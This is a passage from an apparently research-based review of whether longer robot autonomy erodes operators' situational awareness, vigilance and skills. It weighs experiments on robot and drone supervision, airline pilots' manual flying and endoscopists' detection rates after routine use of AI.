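| Image collection, 4 robots | Fewer | Apparently worse |
| Image collection, 4 to 12 robots | About the same | Worse |

Automated path planning relieved the operator of a job that competed with searching, but still left them with live video of the robot's surroundings. With automated image collection, the operator no longer watched the robot approach a place. An operator who watches a robot turn left at a desk and enter a room has a good idea of where the desk and the room are, while one who opens a stored picture of the room later has to work this out from the picture and the map.

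A simpler explanation, also from Lewis and Sycara, is that live video let people drive closer to a victim, and short distances are easier to judge than long ones. If this is the whole explanation, the panoramas gave people a worse view but didn't make them less aware in general.

In either case, the panorama experiments are weak evidence about neglect time, because the operator still had to choose the robots' routes, so the robots could not run any longer without help. A robot that sends stored pictures and also drives itself for ten minutes could cause the same problem, but a robot can drive itself without sending pictures in this form.

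### A partner that needs no instructions

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, varied how long a machine could work alone. They expected greater autonomy to reduce the burden of managing the machine but also to make it more opaque, meaning harder to know what it is doing and what it will do next. They predicted that at some point the added opacity would cancel the benefit.

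In a computer game, 24 students each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent each moved a character around the building. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. Every student played with four versions of the agent:

1. The student ordered each step, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
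2. The student gave combined orders, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose where to look.
4. The student gave one order at the start, and the agent did the rest.

The agent never made a mistake. It searched the way most people did in the game, so that students would find it easy to predict. It told the student when it had finished a task, but nothing else.

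The first two predictions came true. Students found each more autonomous version less demanding to work with, and it needed fewer orders. As autonomy increased, they also ranked their awareness lower, both of what the agent was doing and of what it would do next.

The evidence that performance suffered is weaker. Students took longer on average to finish with the fourth version than with the third, but the differences among the four versions were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that the most autonomous version was not the fastest for 83 percent of the students. With four versions, chance alone would produce 75 percent, so this adds little to the evidence.

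With the fourth version, the student and the agent often made the error of carrying blocks of the same colour, which almost never happened with the other three. The agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often. Teams lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five with the fourth version and three with the first. Johnson and colleagues blame the losses with the first version on the workload of giving so many orders. When asked which team had performed best, 63 percent of the students chose the third version and 17 percent the fourth.

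Carrying blocks of the same colour became a problem when the agent began choosing which block to fetch. Until then, the student had made that choice and so knew which block it was without being told. This fits the idea that operators who delegate a decision lose the knowledge they would have gained by making it.

A simple message such as "fetching the red block" would have prevented most of the duplicated work. Johnson and colleagues left such messages out on purpose, to see what happens when a designer adds autonomy without helping the partners coordinate. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that autonomy can make it hard to tell what a partner is doing, but not that it necessarily does so.

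Two other features of the study limit how well it applies to robot operators. The student and the agent worked on the same sequence of blocks, so each needed to know what the other was doing. An operator whose robots search separate floors has less need to know which room each one is in. The study also measured awareness by a ranking that students gave after playing all four versions, without checking what they actually knew.

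### Larger fleets

An operator also leaves each robot alone for longer when the fleet grows. To study how fleet size affects awareness, Xu and colleagues had six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervise simulated drones inspecting the walls of five buildings. Each pilot did a seven-minute session with each of three fleet sizes. The drones flew by themselves, but pilots could reroute them or take over, for instance when a drone lost its GPS signal.

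The experimenters froze each session three times and asked separate questions about the mission and the drones. A perfect score is 1:

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission: perceiving | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission: understanding | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission: anticipating | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drones: perceiving | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drones: understanding | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
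| Drones: anticipating | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |

Awareness of the drones dropped sharply between five and ten and then hardly changed on average. Awareness of the mission fell much less, from an average of 0.76 to 0.70. The self-rating kept falling, but it is a single figure and so doesn't show this difference.

The improvement in perceiving the mission may be due to the question used to measure it. Pilots had to say which buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones and five buildings, naming all five is a good guess. The questions about drones became harder as the fleet grew, because there were more drones to count and GPS errors became more likely. The figures are a rough guide at best, because there were only six pilots and they differed widely.

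The pilots' descriptions of their methods help to explain the scores. They intervened more with five drones and tried to improve the plan, whereas with 15 most left the flying to the software and dealt with exceptions. One described running through a mental checklist of coverage, finished surfaces, warning sounds and batteries, then starting again at the top. Another had kept track of the drones but had never known their plan, and said he would have known better where to direct his attention if he had known beforehand which surface each drone would start on.

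These results matter most when an employer uses greater autonomy to give each operator more robots. The experiment kept the drones' autonomy the same, so it cannot show how more autonomous drones would affect an operator who still had only five.

### Ground vehicles and drones

The type of vehicle can also affect awareness. Wang and colleagues had 18 people monitor an autonomous vehicle that drove or flew for about ten seconds until up to three others converged on it. An alert sounded, and people then reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order. They did this for a car, which other cars could approach from eight positions, and for a drone, which other drones could approach from 14 positions at three heights.

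They did it with three kinds of information: camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate where each hazard was, or both. After every trial they rated their awareness with SART and their workload with the NASA Task Load Index. The average awareness ratings were:

| | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 |

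People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. They felt that the drone demanded more attention and that they understood the situation less well, although they also reported giving more attention. In all six conditions, people who reported more demand also reported more workload, as expected, because the two questionnaires cover similar things.

The vest improved awareness ratings without significantly changing workload, even when the screens were switched off and people could see nothing. People may well have known more about the hazards, because the vest pointed directly to the hazards. But they can't have known what else was around the vehicle, so their high ratings probably reflect only their awareness of what the task had told them to look for. Analysing the accuracy of people's reports would have helped to settle the question, but Wang and colleagues analysed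 the ratings instead.

This experiment did not vary autonomy or how long operators left a vehicle alone, so it does not test the third premise. It suggests that leaving a drone alone might reduce an operator's situational awareness more than leaving a ground robot alone for the same time, since hazards can come from above and below as well as from the sides. This comparison is uncertain because the drone task had more possible hazards and the vest used a more complicated code for it, with height on the chest and direction on the back.

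### Is there a general trade-off?

Experiments on automation often produce conflicting results. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. It ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between this ranking and each outcome. A correlation of 1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

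When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (average correlation 0.51). When it failed and people had to take over, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34). More automation was also associated with lower situational awareness (−0.29). This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

The result for awareness only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049 in a one-sided test). Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found less awareness with more automation, two found more, and four found no relationship. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the five, with a correlation of −0.84. In two of the four that found no relationship, by Calhoun and colleagues and by Cummings and Mitchell, one person supervised several drones. Some measures of awareness were indirect, such as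 failing to check information or following a wrong recommendation. These measures overlap with the performance that awareness is supposed to explain.

The meta-analysis found that harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Contrary to this pattern, Lewis and Sycara found that a robot that merely collected pictures was a greater risk to awareness than one that planned its own path.

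The conflict is smaller when we consider what people needed to be aware of. In Lewis and Sycara's experiments, automated path planning seems to have reduced operators' knowledge of the robots' positions, which is the part of the job it took over. But operators were better at finding and locating victims, which was still their job. Endsley and Kiris, on the other hand, tested people on the task that the expert system had taken over. Operators may know less about what a robot does alone but more about everything else, as long as they turn their freed attention to something relevant.

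Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off occurs in complicated workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning studied professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. In an exchange with the automation researcher David Kaber, they accept that the meta-analysis chose its 18 experiments reasonably, but doubt that such data can be used to predict performance in a fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so researchers should study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they find.

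Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator experiment was not a proper test. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situational awareness in the wrong way and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off.

The reply is right that one experiment without a clear effect does not refute a pattern across 18. But if the effect depends on the kind of automation, designers cannot assume it will occur in every system. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts are relevant to robot teams because operators in real work can fall back on alarms, colleagues and several displays, and can redirect freed attention in ways that a short laboratory task may not allow. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, help from software left average awareness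 scores unchanged, which fits this view.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a newer meta-analysis of research on cars, describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more once the system was steering, but others did not. Automation that allows people to look away does not always lead them to do so, and those who keep looking avoid at least the loss of situational awareness that comes from looking less often.

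Neglect time also differs from degree of automation. Most of these experiments changed which decisions a machine made, and none isolated the effect of how long the operator had been away. Crandall and colleagues came close when they locked students out of a robot's controls for 5 to 60 seconds, but they measured the robot's performance, not what the students knew about it. An experimenter could repeat the lockout with absences of several minutes, keep the robots and the screen the same, and use a freeze test after each absence to measure what the operator knows about the robot, the team and the mission.

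## Complacency, fading attention and boredom

An operator who has lost track of a robot can usually catch up by looking at it. The fourth premise is that longer neglect time encourages complacency, so that operators look too rarely. This is hard to test because operators also miss faults for other reasons.

### Four ways to miss the same fault

Suppose a robot patrols a chemical plant and measures gas levels. Its sensor freezes and keeps reporting the last normal value while a pipe nearby leaks. The robot drives on, its status light stays green, and an hour later the operator still hasn't noticed. Any of four things could have gone wrong:

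| Cause | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Complacency | Dealt with other robots and never opened this one's readings, because they had always been fine |
| Automation bias | Saw vapour on the robot's camera, but accepted the software's verdict of "no leak" |
| Vigilance decrement | Watched the readings throughout, and would have spotted the flat line in the first ten minutes, but missed it after fifty |
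| Boredom | Had nothing to do, picked up a phone and stopped looking at the screen |

Vigilance decrement is a decline in how well an operator detects faults as a watch goes on. The operator is still trying to find faults, whereas a complacent operator is not looking for them. Boredom is a feeling that leads to a missed fault only if the operator's attention wanders.

These causes need different remedies. A chime might bring the bored operator back to the screen, but it would not help the operator with automation bias, who had already seen the vapour and dismissed it.

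The right remedy for vigilance decrement depends on why detection gets worse, and researchers disagree about the cause. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues cite some researchers who blame under-stimulation from low workload, and a more recent study that found watching for rare signals can be demanding. Extra activity should help if watching is too dull, but an operator who finds it tiring needs a rest.

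### When checking less is sensible

To say that someone checks too little, we need a standard for how much checking is enough. Suppose a robot develops a fault that it does not report once in every ten hours of work, on average. Each minute before the operator notices costs £1.20, and each check takes a few seconds of the operator's attention, worth 10p. If the operator checks every T minutes and a check always reveals the fault, a fault lasts T/2 minutes on average before the operator finds it. The total cost is therefore

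cost per hour = (60 / T) × £0.10 + F × (T / 2) × £1.20

where F is the number of hidden faults per hour. The table compares this robot with an improved one that has a hidden fault only once in 40 hours:

| Time between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Total cost per hour, original robot | Total cost per hour, improved robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | £1.20 | £1.50 | £1.28 |
| 10 min | £0.60 | £1.20 | £0.75 |
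| 20 min | £0.30 | £1.50 | £0.60 |
| 40 min | £0.15 | £2.55 | £0.75 |

The best interval between checks is 10 minutes for the original robot and 20 minutes for the improved one, so an operator can sensibly check half as often after the improvement. Checking the original robot every 20 minutes, or the improved one every 40, is complacent. Such an operator may not find out for a long time, because someone could supervise the improved robot for a whole working week without meeting a hidden fault.

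In general, the best interval is

T = √(2k / (f × c))

where k is the cost of a check, f is the number of hidden faults per minute and c is the cost of each minute that a fault goes unnoticed. Because of the square root, a robot has to become four times as reliable to justify half as many checks. If a leak cost a hundred times as much per minute, the original robot would need a check every minute.

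Checks also cost more when the operator is busy, because another robot has to wait. If each check cost 40p, the best interval for the original robot would be 20 minutes instead of 10. An overloaded operator may therefore be right to check less often, in which case the employer made the mistake by assigning too many robots.

A robot with a longer neglect time does not necessarily need fewer checks. A better path planner lets a robot drive for longer without help but does not stop its gas sensor from freezing. In the running example, the original robots need help every two minutes, so the operator sees each of them often without trying to. If engineers extended neglect time to an hour and the sensor froze as often as before, these incidental checks would disappear. The operator would have to look at the robot about five times between its requests for help to keep to the 10-minute interval.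 The fourth premise is most worrying here, because the operator has to start making deliberate checks just when the robot seems to need less attention.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks and software handled one of them. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identifies the best one. According to the model, the best pattern of checks does not depend on how reliable the software is. This conflicts with the example above, where a robot with fewer hidden faults needs fewer checks, so the result may depend on how the model assigns penalties.

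Applying the model to data from earlier research showed that people with highly and constantly reliable software monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the explanation that they had become complacent. A missed fault alone does not prove complacency either, since even the best schedule of checks leaves gaps.

### Competing tasks and steady reliability

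The classic experiments on complacency come from aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which people were supposed to catch themselves.

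For some people, the software caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software caught a constant percentage were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

When monitoring the systems was their only task, people detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so the failures were not too hard to see. People missed them when they also had other work and the software's reliability was constant.

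High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the software in the constant condition consistently missed many malfunctions. Perhaps people formed a fixed idea of how closely they needed to watch the software, and reconsidered it when the software's reliability changed.

An operator who supervises several robots also has competing tasks. While freeing a stuck robot, the operator can only glance at the others occasionally. Engineers also try to make robots behave consistently, and consistent behavior made people less watchful in the simulator.

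This suggests that the effect of greater autonomy depends on how the employer uses the time it saves. In the running example, an operator with four improved robots has plenty of time to check them, while an operator with ten has no time to check them and they usually work without trouble. The experiments give more reason to expect complacency in the operator with ten robots, although neglect time is the same in both cases.

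The experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues are only indirect evidence about robots. They varied reliability and the number of tasks, not how long the software could run without help. Participants also had one automated system to watch, whereas an operator of several robots who sees one fail might check similar robots more carefully.

### How attention changes over a watch

It is less clear that people rely more on automation as a watch goes on. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones. Software suggested answers to questions about the drones' pictures, and the students accepted or corrected them. The software was right 60 percent of the time for some students and about 87 percent for others.

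In the harder of two picture tasks, students had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones that looked very similar. With the less reliable software, their accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The map showed the drones nearing the end of their routes, so the students may have tried harder once they knew they had nearly finished. With the more reliable software, accuracy followed a similar but weaker pattern.

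The students also accepted the software's suggestions on this task less often as time passed. By the end, they relied on it less than its accuracy justified, which is the opposite of growing complacency. One possible explanation is that assessing the suggestions was a task in itself, and tired students stopped doing it.

However, the experiment measured whether students agreed with the software when a picture required an answer. A robot operator also has to decide to check a robot without being prompted. The students did let more pictures expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes, which is closer to failing to check a robot.

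In another simulated drone mission, which lasted four hours, performance began to decline after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes, at both high and low workload. The experimenters tried to maintain attention with a secondary task and with changes in lighting, but did not find enough evidence that either worked.

Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that continuous, perfect vigilance is impossible. He cites research from aviation, healthcare and security in which attention declined rapidly regardless of expertise or motivation, and concludes that designers should work around this limit instead of relying on training or willpower. This is good advice for a designer who expects someone to watch a screen for a whole shift without a lapse. But although everyone has lapses, motivation may still affect how many they have, as the students' recovery in the last 15 minutes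 suggests.

### Four hours with little to do

Boredom is a familiar problem in drone operations. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a pilot of the Predator military drone who described 90 percent of the job as "sheer boredom". They also cite air traffic control research in which people who reported high boredom reacted more slowly and performed worse than those who reported little.

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied boredom in a four-hour simulation. The mission was to find, track and destroy targets, as in the ten-minute sessions with vehicles that bid for tasks. The vehicles divided the work among themselves, though their schedules were sometimes imperfect, and they needed operator input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory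 control of networked unmanned vehicles* (2010), gives further results from what appears to be the same experiment.

People were distracted almost half the time, and they spent less time fully attending to the task as the hours passed. Hart found that people who gave the mission their full attention for longer tended to perform better, especially at tracking.

The effect on reaction times is uncertain. Mastracchio and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did people's ability to keep their attention on the task. Taken literally, this means people reacted faster as their attention faded, perhaps because of practice. But the sentence reads as a list of things that got worse, so it may mean that people reacted more slowly.

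Some people did well despite long periods of distraction. The second-best performer scored only 1 percent below the best by switching regularly between the mission and other activities. Mastracchio and colleagues report that this person was distracted for almost a third of the time, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues report about 45 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best performer. The higher figure fits better with the experiment's finding that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

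Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. This is plausible, since someone who checks the robots for a minute every ten minutes is distracted 90 percent of the time but could still be checking often enough. The percentage of time a person is distracted is therefore a poor measure of complacency, and an experimenter would also need to know how the checks were spaced.

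The top performers are weaker evidence that distraction does no harm. The average person was distracted for about 44 percent of the time, so someone distracted for "more than a third" could have been more attentive than average. If full attention predicted better performance across the group, most people probably did not switch attention as skilfully as the second-best performer.

Hart concludes that low workload did not necessarily make people perform worse. Her participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in a study with moderate workload. People who kept themselves busier were better at searching for and destroying targets, but their interventions made it harder for the software to track targets.

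Experience with video games was associated with worse performance at destroying hostile targets. In Cummings, Clare and Hart's study, which used short sessions with a similar planner, people with gaming experience had tended to do better. An employer who hires gamers because they do well in a ten-minute test might therefore be choosing the wrong people for four-hour shifts.

Of these experiments, the four-hour simulation comes closest to varying neglect time, because the vehicles needed input at three different intervals. But the figures for distraction and performance combine all three intervals, so they cannot show whether people with 30-minute gaps were more complacent than people with 10-minute gaps.

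Even a comparison between the three groups would be hard to interpret. Hart found that people tended towards the same total amount of activity, well above what the mission required, whatever their assigned level. The people whose vehicles needed the least help found other things to do with them. In this kind of simulation, that could include changing where the vehicles searched. The time between the vehicles' requests was therefore not the same as the time people left them alone. An experimenter testing the fourth premise would have to record both.

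### Alerts that prompt the operator to look

Mkrtchyan and colleagues got the idea for a remedy from the second-best performer, who regularly looked back. They wanted to find out whether a sound could prompt other people to do the same.

Nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. They worked in groups of three, each with a separate mission, and could talk, eat, read or use a laptop. In one session, they heard chimes like a doorbell through wireless headphones. The number of chimes rose and fell in a regular, preset cycle, regardless of what the students or vehicles were doing.

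Two researchers used video recordings to classify each student's attention as directed (watching or using the display), divided (watching while doing something else, such as eating) or distracted. The alerts did not significantly change how students divided their time among these states. Performance did not improve either, and average scores were slightly lower with the alerts. Some students found it confusing to hear a prompt to pay attention when they had already been using the display for some time.

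Few of the students were distracted, so this was a poor test of whether alerts help distracted operators. On average, their attention was directed 64 percent of the time and distracted 12 percent, compared with 34 and 44 percent in Hart's experiment. They also scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored. Their scores did not predict their performance, and the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom.

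The required tasks took up only 2.1 percent of each session, or about five minutes in four hours. The students spent 14.6 percent, or about 35 minutes, using the controls. In the second session they watched the vehicles less, and several said they had learned that they did not need to monitor so closely to meet the mission's objectives. Performance did not differ significantly between the sessions. Checking less after learning how much monitoring a system needs can be good judgement, although a four-hour session may be too short to include the rare fault that would test that judgement.

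Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the alert chimes may have helped the most distracted student. His attention rose and fell with the number of chimes, and he scored above the group's average with alerts but below it without them. However, his own score was lower with alerts than without them, perhaps because that was his first session. He was also the only one of the nine students whose attention had a significant positive correlation with the alerts. With a 5 percent chance of a false positive for each student, the chance of at least one among nine is about 37 percent. The result justifies repeating the experiment with people who are easily distracted, but it doesn't justify installing chimes.

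Alerts might work better if they depended on what the operator is doing. If software could tell that the operator had not looked at a robot for longer than the best interval between checks, it could chime only then and spare operators who were already paying attention. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also suggest basing alerts on the operator's behaviour or the mission.

### Displays of the robot's reasoning

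An alert can make an operator look at a robot, but the operator may still accept a wrong answer. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army study, tested whether it helps to show people why software recommends something. The study used RoboLeader, the software agent from the convoy experiment in which skilled operators may have disengaged at the highest level of help.

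This time, different groups saw different amounts of RoboLeader's reasoning for its suggested routes. Some suggestions were wrong, and the researchers measured how often people accepted those and how long they took to decide.

In the first experiment, people had information only about the convoy's current route. Those who could see RoboLeader's reasoning behaved less complacently. But when the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, people became more complacent, performed worse and were less able to judge how far to trust the software.

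In the second experiment, people also had information about the route that RoboLeader suggested. RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on complacency this time, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information again seemed harmful, since people decided faster but performed worse.

These results make sense if people use an explanation to fill a gap in what they know. In the first experiment, people had no information about the suggested route except what RoboLeader gave them, so its explanation was their best way to judge the route. In the second, they could compare the two routes themselves.

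More explanation is therefore not always better. A robot might report that it is avoiding a corridor because the floor is wet, which helps the operator decide whether to overrule it. If it adds that this report has "moderate confidence" and is 40 minutes old, the operator may not know whether to trust the robot more or less, and the easiest response is then to give up and accept its choice.

Accepting a wrong suggestion could be complacency if the person did not check the map, or automation bias if they checked it and ignored what they saw. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had not settled whether people who go along with an agent are complacent or recognise that they know too little to overrule it. In the first experiment, people had little basis for overruling RoboLeader unless it gave reasons for its suggestions, so some of the apparent complacency may have been a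 sensible response to a lack of information.

The study varied what people knew and what the software told them, but it did not vary how long the vehicles could run without help. It is still relevant to long neglect times, because an operator who returns to a robot after an hour has little information about it, much like the people in the first experiment. A short explanation can make each check quicker, and by the formula above, quicker checks are worth making more often.

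An explanation can also mislead if it is based on the same faulty data as the decision. The robot with the frozen gas sensor would report no leak and give its normal readings as the reason. The operator would learn more from a display showing when the reading last changed.

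## Loss of operator skill

An operator who spots the frozen gas sensor still has to deal with it, perhaps by driving the robot back to the pipe by hand and looking for the leak on camera. The fifth premise is that longer neglect time erodes such skills, because an operator whose robots rarely need help gets little practice at helping them.

### Decayed, never learned or out of date

An operator who takes over a robot stuck between two pallets may wedge it in more tightly for several reasons. The operator may have driven robots out of tight spots every day two years ago but since lost the skill. A newer operator may never have learned it, because the robots have always driven themselves. Or the operator may be an excellent driver who doesn't know that one of the wheels seized up ten minutes ago.

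An excellent driver who has lost track of the robot's present state still has the skill to drive it. A few minutes with the camera and the fault log should be enough to catch up, since the plant operators Bainbridge described took no more than half an hour to get a feel for a whole plant. An operator who has lost a skill needs practice to regain it, and one who never had it usually needs more.

A researcher could distinguish these cases by briefing operators fully before a takeover. Those who only lacked information should then do well. If the others then practise, those who once had the skill should improve faster than those who never did.

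### Which skills go unused

Greater autonomy does not affect all of an operator's skills in the same way:

| Skill | Practice that autonomy removes | Practice that autonomy may add |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | Everyday driving | Awkward rescues, if the team grows |
| Diagnosing faults | Small faults that robots now clear themselves | Unusual faults, if the team grows |
| Planning | Choosing routes and the next job for each robot | Setting goals and priorities for the team |
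| Sharing attention | Little | Choosing which of many robots to look at |

Much of the right-hand column depends on whether the employer adds robots, because an operator with a larger fleet steps in more often. But if the robots have learned to back out of corners by themselves, the operator gets no practice at it, however large the fleet is.

An operator could therefore become better at supervising while becoming worse at driving. The fifth premise is most plausible for steering and diagnosing faults, and least plausible for sharing attention.

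### Remote operators

The best evidence would come from testing the same operators over months or years while their robots became more autonomous. We know of no such study for operators of ground robots, drones or remotely driven cars.

The study closest to this topic is *Performance assessment in the PILOT experiment on board space stations* (Johannes, Salnitski and colleagues, 2016), which analysed how well cosmonauts performed manual docking tasks. Performance differed significantly with the phase of the mission and the number of training tasks, and it was significantly better on the International Space Station than on the older station Mir. This is evidence that manual docking skill can change during a mission, but the study did not examine what happens to that skill when spacecraft dock themselves more often.

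The first US Air Force pilots trained from scratch on the MQ-9 Reaper drone are a clearer example of operators who never learned a skill. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they learned to fly it only over the target zone, while crews near the runway handled take-off and landing. The gap therefore came from dividing the work among people, not from automation. The magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that students now learn to do both from a distance, but the autopilot performs the manoeuvres and the crew is there to ensure safety. Such a crew could know the landing procedure well without ever having landed the aircraft by hand.

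### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers have tested what they can still do without it. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

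In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in people who had kept flying but left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automatic systems switched on or off. When flying by hand, the pilots sometimes had a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and sometimes only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without the flight director.

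The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival, they did not fly significantly worse by hand than with the autopilot. On the approach, which they flew only by hand, they did not fly significantly worse without the flight director than with it. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, and in one of the two hand-flying conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

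The pilots did worse at navigating without the computer that normally tracks the route, a task none of them had practised recently. Four failed to set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point for breaking off the approach and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no errors. Most could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

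Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument failures and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them. The table gives the number of pilots out of 16:

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
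| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed each failure. The difficulty came afterwards, in finding the cause and keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime.

These results fit the idea that unused cognitive skills decay, but Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who had never used it. Some pilots may have performed poorly because they never had the skills. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings.

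Attention is another possible explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who more often reported thinking about something else made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces. But a pilot who still has those skills may also miss a turn just because he or she is daydreaming in the simulator.

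A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), reached the more pessimistic conclusion that automation erodes the fine motor skill used in hand-flying. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand on basic instruments. Accuracy differed significantly among short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, groups with different amounts of practice and training. Long-haul pilots use automation intensively but also make fewer flights a month, so this comparison cannot easily show how much of the difference automation caused.

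### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

Medicine has before-and-after measurements of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

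The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A trial published in June 2026 has since given a different answer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

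| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Polish study, the last two columns cover the same three months, with the AI on for some days and off for others.

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after the AI was removed. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a modest decline but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The inexperienced group's apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 percent disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last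 phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, reports that a Japanese study also found no decline in unaided work over three years. However, the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

A change in patients or working conditions, rather than lost skill, may explain much of the Polish result. The national screening programme stopped in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. Detection with AI in the second period was also no better than detection without it in the first, which suggests such a change but could also mean that the doctors' own performance had dropped enough to cancel the benefit of the AI.

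Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors probably still knew how to recognise an adenoma. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors looked less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to skill decay.

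### From cockpits and clinics to robots

The endoscopy studies are most relevant to an operator who confirms or rejects victims or gas leaks that software has marked on a robot's camera feed. They provide little evidence about steering, because the doctors always moved the camera themselves. The pilot study is more relevant to an operator who lets robots plan and drive. Its results suggest testing whether the operator can work out where a robot is and what has gone wrong, as well as whether they can use the gamepad.

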